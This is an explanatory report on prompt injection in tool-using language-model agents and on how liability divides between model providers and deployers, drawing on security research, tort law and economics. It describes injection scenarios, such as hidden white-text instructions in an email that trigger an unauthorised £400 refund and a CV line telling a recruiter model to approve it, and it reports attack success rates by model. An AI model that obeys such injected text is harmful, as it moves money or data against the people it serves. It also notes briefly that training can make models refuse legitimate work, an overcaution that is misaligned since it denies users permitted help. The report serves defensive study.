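# Who Is Responsible for Prompt Injection and Other Model-Level Flaws: AI Providers or Deployers

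## Prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and the parties involved

A large language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Companies build chatbots, search tools and office assistants on these models. Increasingly, they also connect the models to other software, so that a model's output can send an email, change a record or move money. A model connected in this way is called an agent, and each request it sends to the other software is a tool call. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction, although that person had no right to give one.

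The weakness lies in the model, but the damage depends on what the model can reach. Responsibility is disputed because often one company trains the model and another decides what to connect it to. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row. Recorded incidents are still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media reported that "excessive agency", OWASP's term for damaging actions that follow from a model's output, rose to third place.

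### One sequence of tokens

An agent that answers customers' emails works from at least three kinds of text: the developer's standing instructions, the request that started the task, and outside material such as the email itself. The developer's program sends these as separate messages labeled by role. "System" marks instructions on how the model should behave, "user" marks a person's request, and "assistant" marks the model's earlier replies. Agents add a "tool" role for outside material.

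A piece of software called a chat template then joins the separate messages into a single string, usually with a marker at each boundary. The string becomes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", and the model only continues that sequence. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models will continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

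A role marker is a token that changes what the model is likely to produce next only because training has given it that effect. It doesn't enforce a permission, as an operating system does when it checks whether a program may write to a file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, "only ever 'next token'", and that a complete fix may therefore never come. Databases can keep data and instructions apart, which is why the title distinguishes prompt injection from SQL injection.

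Model providers train their models to give system text priority over the user's text and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for that ranking inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined which role the model assigned to text, the classifier should have reported "tool" almost every time. Across four openly released models, it instead gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and "tool" never more than 20. The models represented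 text that sounded like a user as user text, whatever its label, and the more strongly they did this with a command hidden in a web page, the more often an agent carried it out.

Ye and colleagues tested four mid-sized models and left larger ones to future work, so the strongest commercial models may keep roles apart better. Still, the result gives one reason why labels fail as a boundary. Anyone who can write an email can choose how it sounds, even though the model provider controls the markers.

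A business that buys access to a model usually doesn't handle the markers. OpenAI tells users of its open-weight gpt-oss models (models whose files anyone can download) that they don't need to worry about the message format if they use an API or a hosting service, because the host's software does the formatting. An API (application programming interface) here is a connection through which a customer's program sends text to a model on someone else's servers. The customer can put its own labels around untrusted text, which David C grants makes injection harder, but those labels are tokens too.

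### The flaws and the refund agent

A shop might have a customer-service agent that reads the support inbox, looks up orders and can issue refunds, using a model it calls through an API. This design is realistic. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives a support agent that reads email and refunds payments as a first example of software that takes in untrusted text while holding real authority.

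In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters instructions into the system themselves. For example, a visitor types into the shop's chat window that the refund rules have changed and that the agent should disregard the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the system will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In the shop's case, the attacker could send an email containing an instruction to the agent.

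A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules, for example by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, which violate a safety policy, from prompt injection, which makes the model or application treat an attacker's content as instructions, but accepts that the two overlap. Other sources use the terms loosely. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only if it imitates a more privileged role, while OWASP's definition of injection also covers input from a legitimate user that happens to change the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

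An unsafe tool call is a request for an action that is harmful or that nobody authorised. Injection can produce one, but so can an ordinary mistake, such as when an agent misreads a decimal point and refunds £500 on a £50 order. A hallucinated action needs no attacker either. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who answers for failures in language-model applications, defines a hallucination as fluent output without support in the model's input, the documents supplied to it or the world. It becomes a hallucinated action when the agent acts on it or reports something it never did, for example by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when it never called the refund tool.

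### From inbox to refund

Four parties can affect whether the email causes money to move. The model provider trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The platform provider hosts models and sells access to them, whether or not it trained them. The application developer builds the product around the model, and the deployer, here the shop, uses it. Chaturvedi and colleagues assign the training data, the weights (the numbers set during training), the safety training and the release decision to the model provider; prompts, tools and guardrails to the application developer; and policy, staff roles, review and the authority to overrule to the deployer. They do not list the platform provider separately, although it can also act on the email.

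Suppose the email complains that a parcel never arrived. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction for the agent to refund £400 to a specified account. It is written like a message from the shop's management.

The first chance to stop the attack comes when the application developer's code fetches the email. The code could strip out invisible text or pass the message through a detector, and the shop could limit the agent to mail from addresses with an open order. Neither safeguard is dependable, since an attacker can place an order, and David C warns that blocking known phrases achieves little when there are endless ways to reword them.

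The email next goes to the platform provider's servers, where it joins the developer's instructions in the token sequence. A host that screens inputs could flag it here. The model then either treats the note as part of a customer's complaint or produces a refund call with the attacker's amount and account. The model provider's training largely determines which is more likely. The other parties can influence this step mainly by choosing the model. In Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls about three times as often as flagship ones.

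No money has moved yet, because the refund call is only text naming a tool, an amount and a destination, and the application has to decide what to do with it. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers tend to conflate: capability gating, which determines which tools the agent has, and per-call authorisation, which determines whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. The £400 refund would pass a format check, because the amount is a number and the account number is well formed. A list of permitted destinations or a £100 limit would stop it. The developer has to build those checks, and the shop has to supply the figures from records that the model cannot alter. The frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited leave this job to whoever assembles the application.

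Some emails would pass both checks. A real customer who received the parcel might plant a note asking for a £40 refund to the card that paid for it. To catch this, the software must compare the tool call with the delivery record, or a member of staff must review it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend human approval for payments but caution that people who see too many confirmations learn to click without reading.

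Surapani and colleagues note that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms also let customers limit the tools or services open to an agent, but that these permissions do not record which customer's task justifies a given call. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can confirm who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a check close to the payment has firmer control over the action but much less context than a check close to the model. In the shop's case, different companies run the model and the payment service.

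One company can hold several of the four roles. A model provider that sells its own email assistant is also the platform provider and the application developer, so when it describes injection as a matter for the application developer, it is referring to itself. A shop that writes its own agent is both developer and deployer. If it also runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it becomes the platform provider too, and may take over the message formatting that a host would have done. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that model providers update weights and safety layers after release, while deployers change prompts and document collections, so the agent that issued the refund may differ from the one that was tested.

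### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers translated their code with a program called a compiler, which had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer lacked permission to write to that file, but the compiler had it and overwrote the billing records.

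Hardy then asks "Who is to blame?" and has trouble answering. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. The compiler "serves two masters", the customer and the company, and could not specify whose authority it was using for which file. Hardy proposed that the customer hand over a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer without that permission would have no capability to hand over.

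The refund agent also serves two masters, the shop that gave it the refund tool and whoever wrote the text it reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in agent security. Surapani and colleagues list three ways the problem is new in agents: the component that decides is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, authority passes through a chain of people, companies and programs, and the hostile request arrives as content inside a document, whereas Hardy's customer had to supply a file name in the input meant for it. David C goes further and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", because engineers could fix the compiler but can only reduce the risk and impact with a model.

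Whether the shop's refund qualifies depends on the definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires only that injected content turn an agent's legitimate authority to the attacker's ends, as happened with the refund. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) is narrower, requiring that the agent have permission for a resource and that the authenticated user who started the task lack it. An employee who gets everyone's salaries from an agent without being allowed to see them meets that test. The refund meets it if the emailing customer counts as the user, but not if the user is a shop assistant who is allowed to issue refunds, even though the attack is the same.

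David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading a stranger's email, the agent could then only ask for a refund, as the stranger could. That would stop the attack, but also the automatic refunds the shop wanted an agent for. A capability in Hardy's style would be a middle course. For each email, the agent would receive a permission to refund only that order, and only to the original card. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces such limits from end to end.

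### Five meanings of "responsible"

Hardy's question is hard partly because blame involves several questions. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For flaws in models, it helps to divide the duties further and set moral blame aside. "Responsible" can then mean five things: causing the flaw, having to fix it, having to disclose it, having to limit its effects, and having to pay for the harm.

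The model provider caused the flaw by training and releasing a model that does not keep instructions apart from data, but the £400 loss has more causes. Porter and colleagues ask only whether an actor was *a* cause, and suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result. Here the set consists of the susceptible model, the unfiltered email, the refund tool with no check on destinations and the attacker's note. If any one is removed, the others no longer produce the refund. The attacker, the model provider, the developer and the shop can therefore all be causes, and a company does not clear itself by showing that someone else was a cause.

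Only the model provider can retrain a closed model, so it is the natural candidate to fix the flaw. But Porter and colleagues hold that whoever bears a duty should be able to fulfil it in practice. If David C is right that there may never be a complete fix, the provider can be expected only to make steady improvements. The missing check on destinations is a separate defect that the developer could fix right away.

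What each party discloses depends on what it knows, and here each knows something different. The model provider has its own test results on how often the model follows injected instructions. The developer knows that the refund tool accepts any account number, but the shop may not know this. The shop knows that it has lost money, and perhaps that the agent showed a customer's order to a stranger.

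The developer and the shop are mostly responsible for limiting the effects, since they set the permissions, the ceiling and the approval step. They can do this without changing the model, and they would have reason to do it even if the model resisted injection well, because a ceiling also catches mistakes such as a misread decimal point.

The shop loses the money as soon as the transfer clears. The attacker owes it but may be impossible to find. Whether the shop can recover it from the developer, the platform provider or the model provider depends on its contracts and on the law, so who pays may not match the answers to the other four questions. A contract can leave the whole loss with the shop even if everyone agrees that the flaw was in the model.

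## Arguments for holding the provider or the deployer responsible

Unless a contract or a court moves it, the £400 loss stays with the shop. People who argue about where it should go tend to share one principle: responsibility belongs with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. They disagree about who that is. The case for the model provider goes like this:

1. Only the model provider can change how the model responds to instructions hidden in the text it reads.
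2. One improvement reaches every application built on the model.
3. The provider knows its own test results, while customers cannot inspect the model or stop the provider from changing it.
4. The party that can reduce a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it.
5. Therefore the model provider should be responsible.

The case for the deployer, assuming that it builds its own application, uses the same principle:

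1. The deployer chooses the agent's tools, data and permissions.
2. The deployer knows what a failure would cost.
3. Nobody can remove the flaw entirely, so somebody has to limit the damage whatever the provider does.
4. The party that can reduce a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it.
5. Therefore the deployer should be responsible.

Both arguments show that one party can do something useful that the other can't, but neither shows that this is the cheaper option or that only one party should act.

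### Control and knowledge

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues for holding providers responsible in a model bill on product liability. The bill describes developers of the most powerful models as having "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms, and concludes that they are best placed to prevent harm. That conclusion does not follow, because exclusive access means only that nobody else can use those controls. A deployer's own control, such as a shop's limit on refunds, might still prevent more harm for less money.

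The provider's control also depends on the kind of model. A company that downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and gets an improved version only if it downloads the new files. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that open models make it harder to divide liability among the model maker, the cloud provider, the deployer and the user. The provider has much more complete control over a model that customers use through an API.

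Customers of a hosted model can send it test attacks and count how often they succeed, but the results apply only to the version tested. Customers cannot see how the provider trained the model, and the provider may not know what a customer has connected it to.

This split matters because a sensible precaution depends on both the probability of an accident and the harm it would do. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts" (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), describes the Learned Hand test, which American courts use for negligence. Under this test, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the product of the two. For a hijacked agent, the provider usually knows more about the probability and the deployer more about the harm, so neither can estimate the product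 well alone.

Deployers differ in how much they know. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a brokerage using a generic model is far more likely than the model's developer to have an advantage in reducing securities-law risks, partly because it has a compliance team. The essay grants that holding the provider liable is more tempting when the user is an individual. A small shop that buys a finished email assistant is closer to the individual, because it may not even be able to choose the assistant's tools.

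Other research supports holding the provider responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a 2024 paper on lessons from nuclear power, reports that economic analyses tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous or as the developer's advantage in information grows. However, the paper is about catastrophes. Deployers can still limit smaller losses with controls such as a £100 cap on refunds, which works as well on a very autonomous agent as on a simple one, as long as the agent can't change it.

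The claim that nobody can remove the flaw entirely supports only part of the deployer argument. It gives the shop a good reason to set a ceiling, but it doesn't excuse a provider for failing to halve the number of successful attacks when it could.

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece by an author at a security company, proposes making each party responsible for what it controls. For agents that organisations build themselves, the deploying organisation would be responsible for system design, data flows and operational security, and the model provider for the integrity of the model and the safeguards of its platform. This division doesn't settle how much each party should spend on its duties, which is what they disagree about.

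### Thacker's argument about the root cause

*Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, by Joseph Thacker, makes a more technical argument for holding the deployer responsible. Thacker, who finds security flaws for the bug bounties that companies pay outside researchers, argues that injection is usually a "delivery mechanism". He estimates that around 95 per cent of the time, the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do next.

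His example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends a message that gets the assistant to put private information in its summary. The attacker then needs a way to receive that information. The user's browser could automatically load an image whose web address contains it, or the assistant could email it out or request a web page with the information in its address.

The application can close each route separately by loading images only from trusted sites, asking the user before sending any email, and letting the assistant open only web addresses the user supplied. Thacker complains that companies often treat reports of different routes as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection". A company that did so could fix one route and leave the others open.

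Thacker's argument is convincing as advice on repairs but weaker as a claim about root causes, because a model that ignored the attacker's message would have closed all three routes at once. He locates the root cause in the application because he thinks injection itself may be unavoidable, so his view of the cause depends on what he thinks engineers can fix. That reasoning would weaken if providers learned to make injection rare.

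Thacker also concedes an exception, in which he would call the injection a vulnerability in its own right. Suppose a company uses a model to read security logs and raise alerts, and an attacker plants text in the logs that makes the model ignore a real threat. The harm is a missing alert, so there is no outgoing email to block and no tool to take away. A person could review every alert, but that would defeat the purpose of the system. Thacker says this leaves adjusting the prompt, filtering the input, training the model better and accepting the risk.

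He extends the exception to other applications in which a model makes critical decisions from user input without oversight. That could be a large class, including the recruiter's model that approves a CV because of a hidden line and a model that decides which complaints deserve a refund. His three main examples all involve stolen data, which has to leave by some route that a developer can close. When the application's output is a judgement, the developer has much less to restrict and the quality of the model matters more.

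### The model as a component

Product liability law has long dealt with a similar dispute over whether the maker of a part must pay when the finished machine injures someone. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court considered the case of a worker at a microwave-oven plant who reached into a metal press to remove scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed the worker's hand. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when interrupted. But another company had drawn the line's layout to the factory's specifications and placed a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off.

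The court adopted a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A component supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise, the supplier of a sound component is generally not liable for harm caused by what others build with it.

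The reasons for the rule are partly economic. Without it, a supplier would have to scrutinise products it had no role in developing and acquire the expertise of the business already responsible for them. This reasoning applies well to general-purpose models, because the same model might process refunds, screen CVs and read security logs. Its provider is unlikely to become an expert in all three.

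A model provider could therefore compare its model to the press, a sound part that the buyer ran without a guard. The shop could reasonably reply that the model, unlike the press, is itself defective. A federal trial court found that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory, whereas the model tends to follow hidden instructions even before any customer connects a tool.

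The rule doesn't settle who is right, because people can disagree about what counts as a sound model. If every model on sale sometimes obeys injected instructions, doing so is weak evidence that a particular model is defective. Comparing models would be more useful. Mellafe Zuvic's tests showed that models differ widely in how often they attempt unauthorised calls, and a provider whose model did much worse than others at the same price would find it harder to argue that its model was sound.

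Participation is easier to judge. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, a supplier is not liable merely for giving technical advice about a component, but can be liable for designing the component to perform specifically as part of the finished product. A provider that publishes a general guide to building agents is probably not liable on this ground, but one whose engineers design the refund agent with the shop may be.

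*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) applies component law to AI and proposes that courts consider the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether suppliers should have foreseen particular uses and risks, and how much each party participated in the outcome. Most of these factors raise again the questions of cost and knowledge that the two original arguments left open. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that at least one American court has let component-maker claims go forward against a technology supplier, Google, in a case about the chatbot company Character.AI.

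### The cheapest cost avoider

Both sides share a principle that comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) took economic efficiency in accident law to mean minimizing the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. That suggests placing the cost of an accident on the party that can most cheaply avoid the accident. If nobody knows who that is, they would place the cost on the party that can most cheaply bargain to get the right party to act.

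Calabresi and Hirschoff turned this into a test for courts. The court decides which party was better placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison, and does not have to work out which precautions were worth taking. They acknowledge that one party may be better placed to compare the costs and the other to act, in which case the court has to weigh one advantage against the other. Prompt injection is an awkward case of this kind because the provider's test results bear on permissions that only the deployer can change.

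Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that product liability can handle systems that learn and change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise finds that AI largely fits traditional liability rules. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Sharkey's use of the cheapest cost avoider principle makes the opacity of AI models less of an obstacle, because the aim is only to reduce the social cost of accidents. A court may therefore not need an explanation of the model's inner workings, but it still needs to know what each precaution costs and achieves.

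Some invented figures illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that 10,000 deployers build agents on the same model, and each loses $5,000 a year to one hijack, for a total of $50 million. The provider can spend $3 million a year on training that halves the number of hijacks. Each deployer can spend $1,000 a year restricting its agent's tools, or $10 million in total. The table gives the total yearly cost of precautions and remaining losses when the restrictions work well and when they work badly.

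| Precautions taken | Restrictions cut the loss per hijack by 80% | Restrictions cut the loss per hijack by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million |
| Training only | $28 million | $28 million |
| Restrictions only | $20 million | $45 million |
| Both | $18 million | $30.5 million |

If restrictions cut the loss by 80 per cent, the deployers are the cheapest cost avoiders, with a total cost, including remaining losses, of $20 million against $28 million for the provider. But leaving everything to them wastes $2 million, because even with restrictions in place, training costs $3 million and prevents 5,000 hijacks that would each cause a $1,000 loss, saving $5 million.

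If restrictions cut the loss by only 30 per cent, the provider should train the model and the deployers should not restrict their tools. Training would leave $25 million in losses, and restrictions would cost $10 million to save $7.5 million of that. Without training, restrictions would save $15 million, so deployers who doubt that the provider will train the model have good reason to pay for restrictions that would be wasteful if it did.

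Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, analysed accidents in which both the injurer's care and the victim's care affect the loss. The best outcome in his model may require care from both, so the model does not single out one party to prevent the loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that when several parties can each reduce a harm, holding only some of them liable encourages the others to underinvest in reducing it.

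### Why no single customer would fund the training

The training costs $3 million, which is less than it would save deployers collectively but far more than it would save any one of them. A deployer with unrestricted tools would save $2,500 a year, and one with well-restricted tools would save only $500. If deployers split the cost equally, each would pay $300. Each would still prefer that the others pay, since every deployer gets the improved model whether or not it contributed. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of reaching an agreement.

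A contract with the provider could avoid this problem. The provider already deals with all 10,000 customers and could add $300 to each annual fee. A deployer with restricted tools would be $200 better off, and nobody would need to organise a collection. If it is unclear who the cheapest avoider is, this is a reason to start with the provider, because it can most easily arrange the bargain.

Bargaining may still lead to too little investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which one provider sells a model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add training of their own before they compete for customers. Because the firms bear the cost of accidents, a safer model is worth more to them and the provider can charge more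 for it, but the provider keeps only part of that extra value.

With fixed subscription fees, the provider's share equals its bargaining power, φ, a number between 0 and 1. When the firms also do some training, the provider invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the level that would maximise the industry's profit, where ρ measures how well the provider's safety data carries over to the firms' own tasks. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider invests about a quarter of that level. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more investment, but they do not do so when each negotiates its fee separately with the provider. Tsoy finds a similar pattern when the provider is liable for accidents. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and treats the firms as identical, so the fraction illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

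Deployers have a similar problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when a deployer works on checking its agents' output, it creates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use. The deployer therefore pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit. A shop that found a good way to compare refund requests with delivery records would be in that position.

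### When customers cannot see how robust a model is

In Tsoy's model, the firms know how safe the product is when they negotiate. Real customers often don't, and Shavell used restaurants and food poisoning to show why that matters. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a careful restaurant can charge more. But if they know only the average risk, they can't tell which restaurants spend money on hygiene. Those restaurants can't recover the cost, so inadequate care persists.

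The $300 fee has the same weakness, because deployers may know that agents are hijacked about once a year and still be unable to tell whether this provider's training halved that rate. A rival that skipped the training could make the same promise and charge less. Shavell assumed many competing sellers, and a market with a few large model providers may do better, especially if independent testers publish comparisons that customers trust.

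One remedy is a guarantee, which Shavell noted customers might insist on if they realise they don't know the risk. A guarantee would in effect make the seller strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it was careless. A provider that had to cover all losses would pay for the training. But a deployer whose losses are fully covered has no reason to spend $1,000 on restrictions, so when restrictions work well, the total rises from $18 million to $28 million.

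With these figures, splitting every loss by a fixed percentage doesn't make both precautions worthwhile either. Once deployers have restricted their tools, training prevents $5 million in losses, so the provider needs to bear at least 60 per cent of losses to justify spending $3 million on it. Once the provider has trained the model, restrictions prevent $2,000 in losses from each deployer's agent, so a deployer needs to bear at least 50 per cent to justify spending $1,000 on them. These minimum shares add up to 110 per cent.

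Rules that make liability depend on conduct can do better. Under a negligence rule, the provider would pay for losses only if it had skipped the training. It would therefore spend the $3 million, and the deployers would restrict their tools because they would bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the provider would pay for every loss except those of deployers who had left their tools unrestricted. Both would again take precautions, and the total cost would be $18 million.

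Shavell found that either rule can work when customers know the average risk. When they misjudge the average risk, only strict liability with the defence can give the right result, and it doesn't always do so. Axios describes the choice between strict liability and a duty to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute over AI agents. In the example, the two rules differ mainly in who bears the last $5 million of losses, which no worthwhile precaution prevents. In *Sharing Residual Liability* (2016), Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi examine how to divide such losses.

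Both rules require a court to know what reasonable care was. If restrictions cut losses by only 30 per cent, a court that insisted on them would make deployers spend $10 million to save $7.5 million. The parties also have to predict the court's view. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that placing liability on the cheapest avoider can fail when neither party can observe the other's costs, because they cannot tell in advance which of them the court will hold liable. A similar failure can happen even when both know the costs. In one of Calabresi and Hirschoff's examples, an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 but leaves it to the victim, who could prevent it for $50 and would lose any claim by not doing so.

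All these figures are also based on the deployer suffering the loss. If the hijacked agent leaks the shop's customer records, the customers are harmed but had no part in negotiating the fee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts divide losses between provider and deployer but do nothing for the injured person. The two companies could then agree on terms that suit them both but lead them to take too little care.

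### The facts that would decide it

The conclusion depends most on how effective each precaution is. With the other figures unchanged, restrictions alone beat training alone only if they cut the loss per hijack by more than 64 per cent. Once the provider has trained the model, restrictions are worth adding if they cut that loss by more than 40 per cent. Training remains worthwhile alongside restrictions until the restrictions cut the loss by 88 per cent. Two people who accept the same principle will therefore reach different conclusions if one believes that restrictions stop nearly all the damage and the other believes that they stop a third of it.

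The answer also reverses if restrictions cost each deployer more than $2,000, because training alone is then the cheapest course even when restrictions prevent 80 per cent of the loss. That cost includes the value of whatever the agent can no longer do. Thacker's safest remedy for one of his bugs is never to let the assistant make web requests, which would barely affect an email summariser but would ruin a research assistant. Training also has a hidden cost if it makes a model refuse legitimate work.

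If customers could measure a model's resistance to prompt injection before buying and after each update, they could pay more for a more resistant one, and there would be less need for the law to intervene. If they can't, the provider's test results are the best evidence of whether it took reasonable care, and the provider decides who sees them.

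## Experiments on making the model itself resist

In the invented example of 10,000 deployers, the model provider halved the number of hijacked agents by training its model better. Researchers have been trying to make models resist injection since at least 2024. Some teach the model to rank instructions by source, some train it on pairs of good and bad replies to injected text, and some change its design so that every token is marked with its source. These methods change the model's weights, so only the provider can use them on a closed model.

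### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) described a way to train a model to prioritize system text over user text, and user text over outside material.

The researchers generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicted a higher-ranked one, paired each with the reply the model should give, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce those replies. In a conflict, the right reply was the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. When the two instructions were compatible, as when a user asks a shop's assistant to answer in French, the model was meant to follow both. A second stage of training rewarded replies that followed the ranking.

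*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) credits this work with making models more robust when instructions conflict. It also distinguishes two ways an injection can succeed. The model may wrongly treat outside content as an instruction, or it may wrongly let that content override a higher-ranked instruction. The refund email is an example of the first. The hidden note doesn't contradict the shop's instructions, because the shop wants its agent to issue refunds. A ranking that only settles conflicts would not help here, so the model has to learn the stricter rule that text in a customer's email is never a command.

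The approach is still in use, and *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers training data of this kind for the most advanced models. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the boundary as brittle in recent tests of commercial models, which can internally give more weight to a user's request than to the system message it conflicts with. Some tests are also easier than real use. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an established test, gives the model ready-made tool calls and results. A good score on IHEval is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do when it decides for itself when to call the refund tool.

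### Training on pairs of replies

SecAlign, a method that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in 2024, teaches the stricter rule directly. Training starts from an ordinary task, such as summarising a product review. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the review and prepare two replies, one that summarises the review and one that obeys the planted instruction. They then train the model to prefer the first, using a technique called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

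loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a reply, p₀ is that probability before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the good reply becomes more probable relative to the bad one. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model only on the good reply, whereas this method also trains it directly against the bad one.

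The formula does not require the bad reply's probability to reach zero. Training also covers only the injections in the training set, so resistance to others depends on how well the model generalises.

Meta SecAlign, released in 2025, applied the method to Meta's open-weight Llama models and added a separate message role for untrusted data. The defence therefore depends partly on the application developer. If the refund agent's code pastes the customer's email into the user's message instead of the new role, nothing marks the email as untrusted data.

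Training can also make a model ignore too much. A user who asks an agent to follow the steps in an attached form wants it to obey text inside a document, and a model that ignored all such text couldn't do the job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's current method, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red generates attacks for training. This training aims to strengthen the model's resistance while preserving its ability to complete legitimate tasks.

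### Marking every token

In a standard model, the word "refund" starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the shop or from a stranger's email. Ye and colleagues found that role markers only weakly help the model distinguish the two sources.

*Instructional Segment Embedding*, a 2024 paper, changes the model's design. The software that assembles the input labels each token with its source, and the model adds a list of numbers representing that source, learned in training, to the list that represents the token. An attacker can imitate a manager's tone but can't change the label, because the software assigns it.

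But the model still has to learn what to do with the label. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the technique with five levels of priority and found that it mainly changed how readily the model refused, with less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts. That is a modest result for a design meant to separate instructions from data, because a model that refuses more often will stop some attacks but also reject some customers' legitimate requests.

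### One application, seven models

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a concert-ticket site and ran it with seven models to test whether the choice of model matters when the application stays the same. The site's assistant has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The researchers deliberately left out any check on addresses, so the assistant can reach an administrative interface on the same machine that is closed to outsiders.

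In April 2026 the researchers tried four direct attacks, typed into the chat, and one indirect attack, planted in a concert review. They tried each attack ten times on each model, all within one conversation. They fixed the wording in advance and did not tune it to any model. They also wrote a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt stopped every direct attack on every model, and the last column of the table shows how the indirect attack fared against it.

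| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded (of 40) | Indirect, basic prompt (of 10) | Indirect, stricter prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
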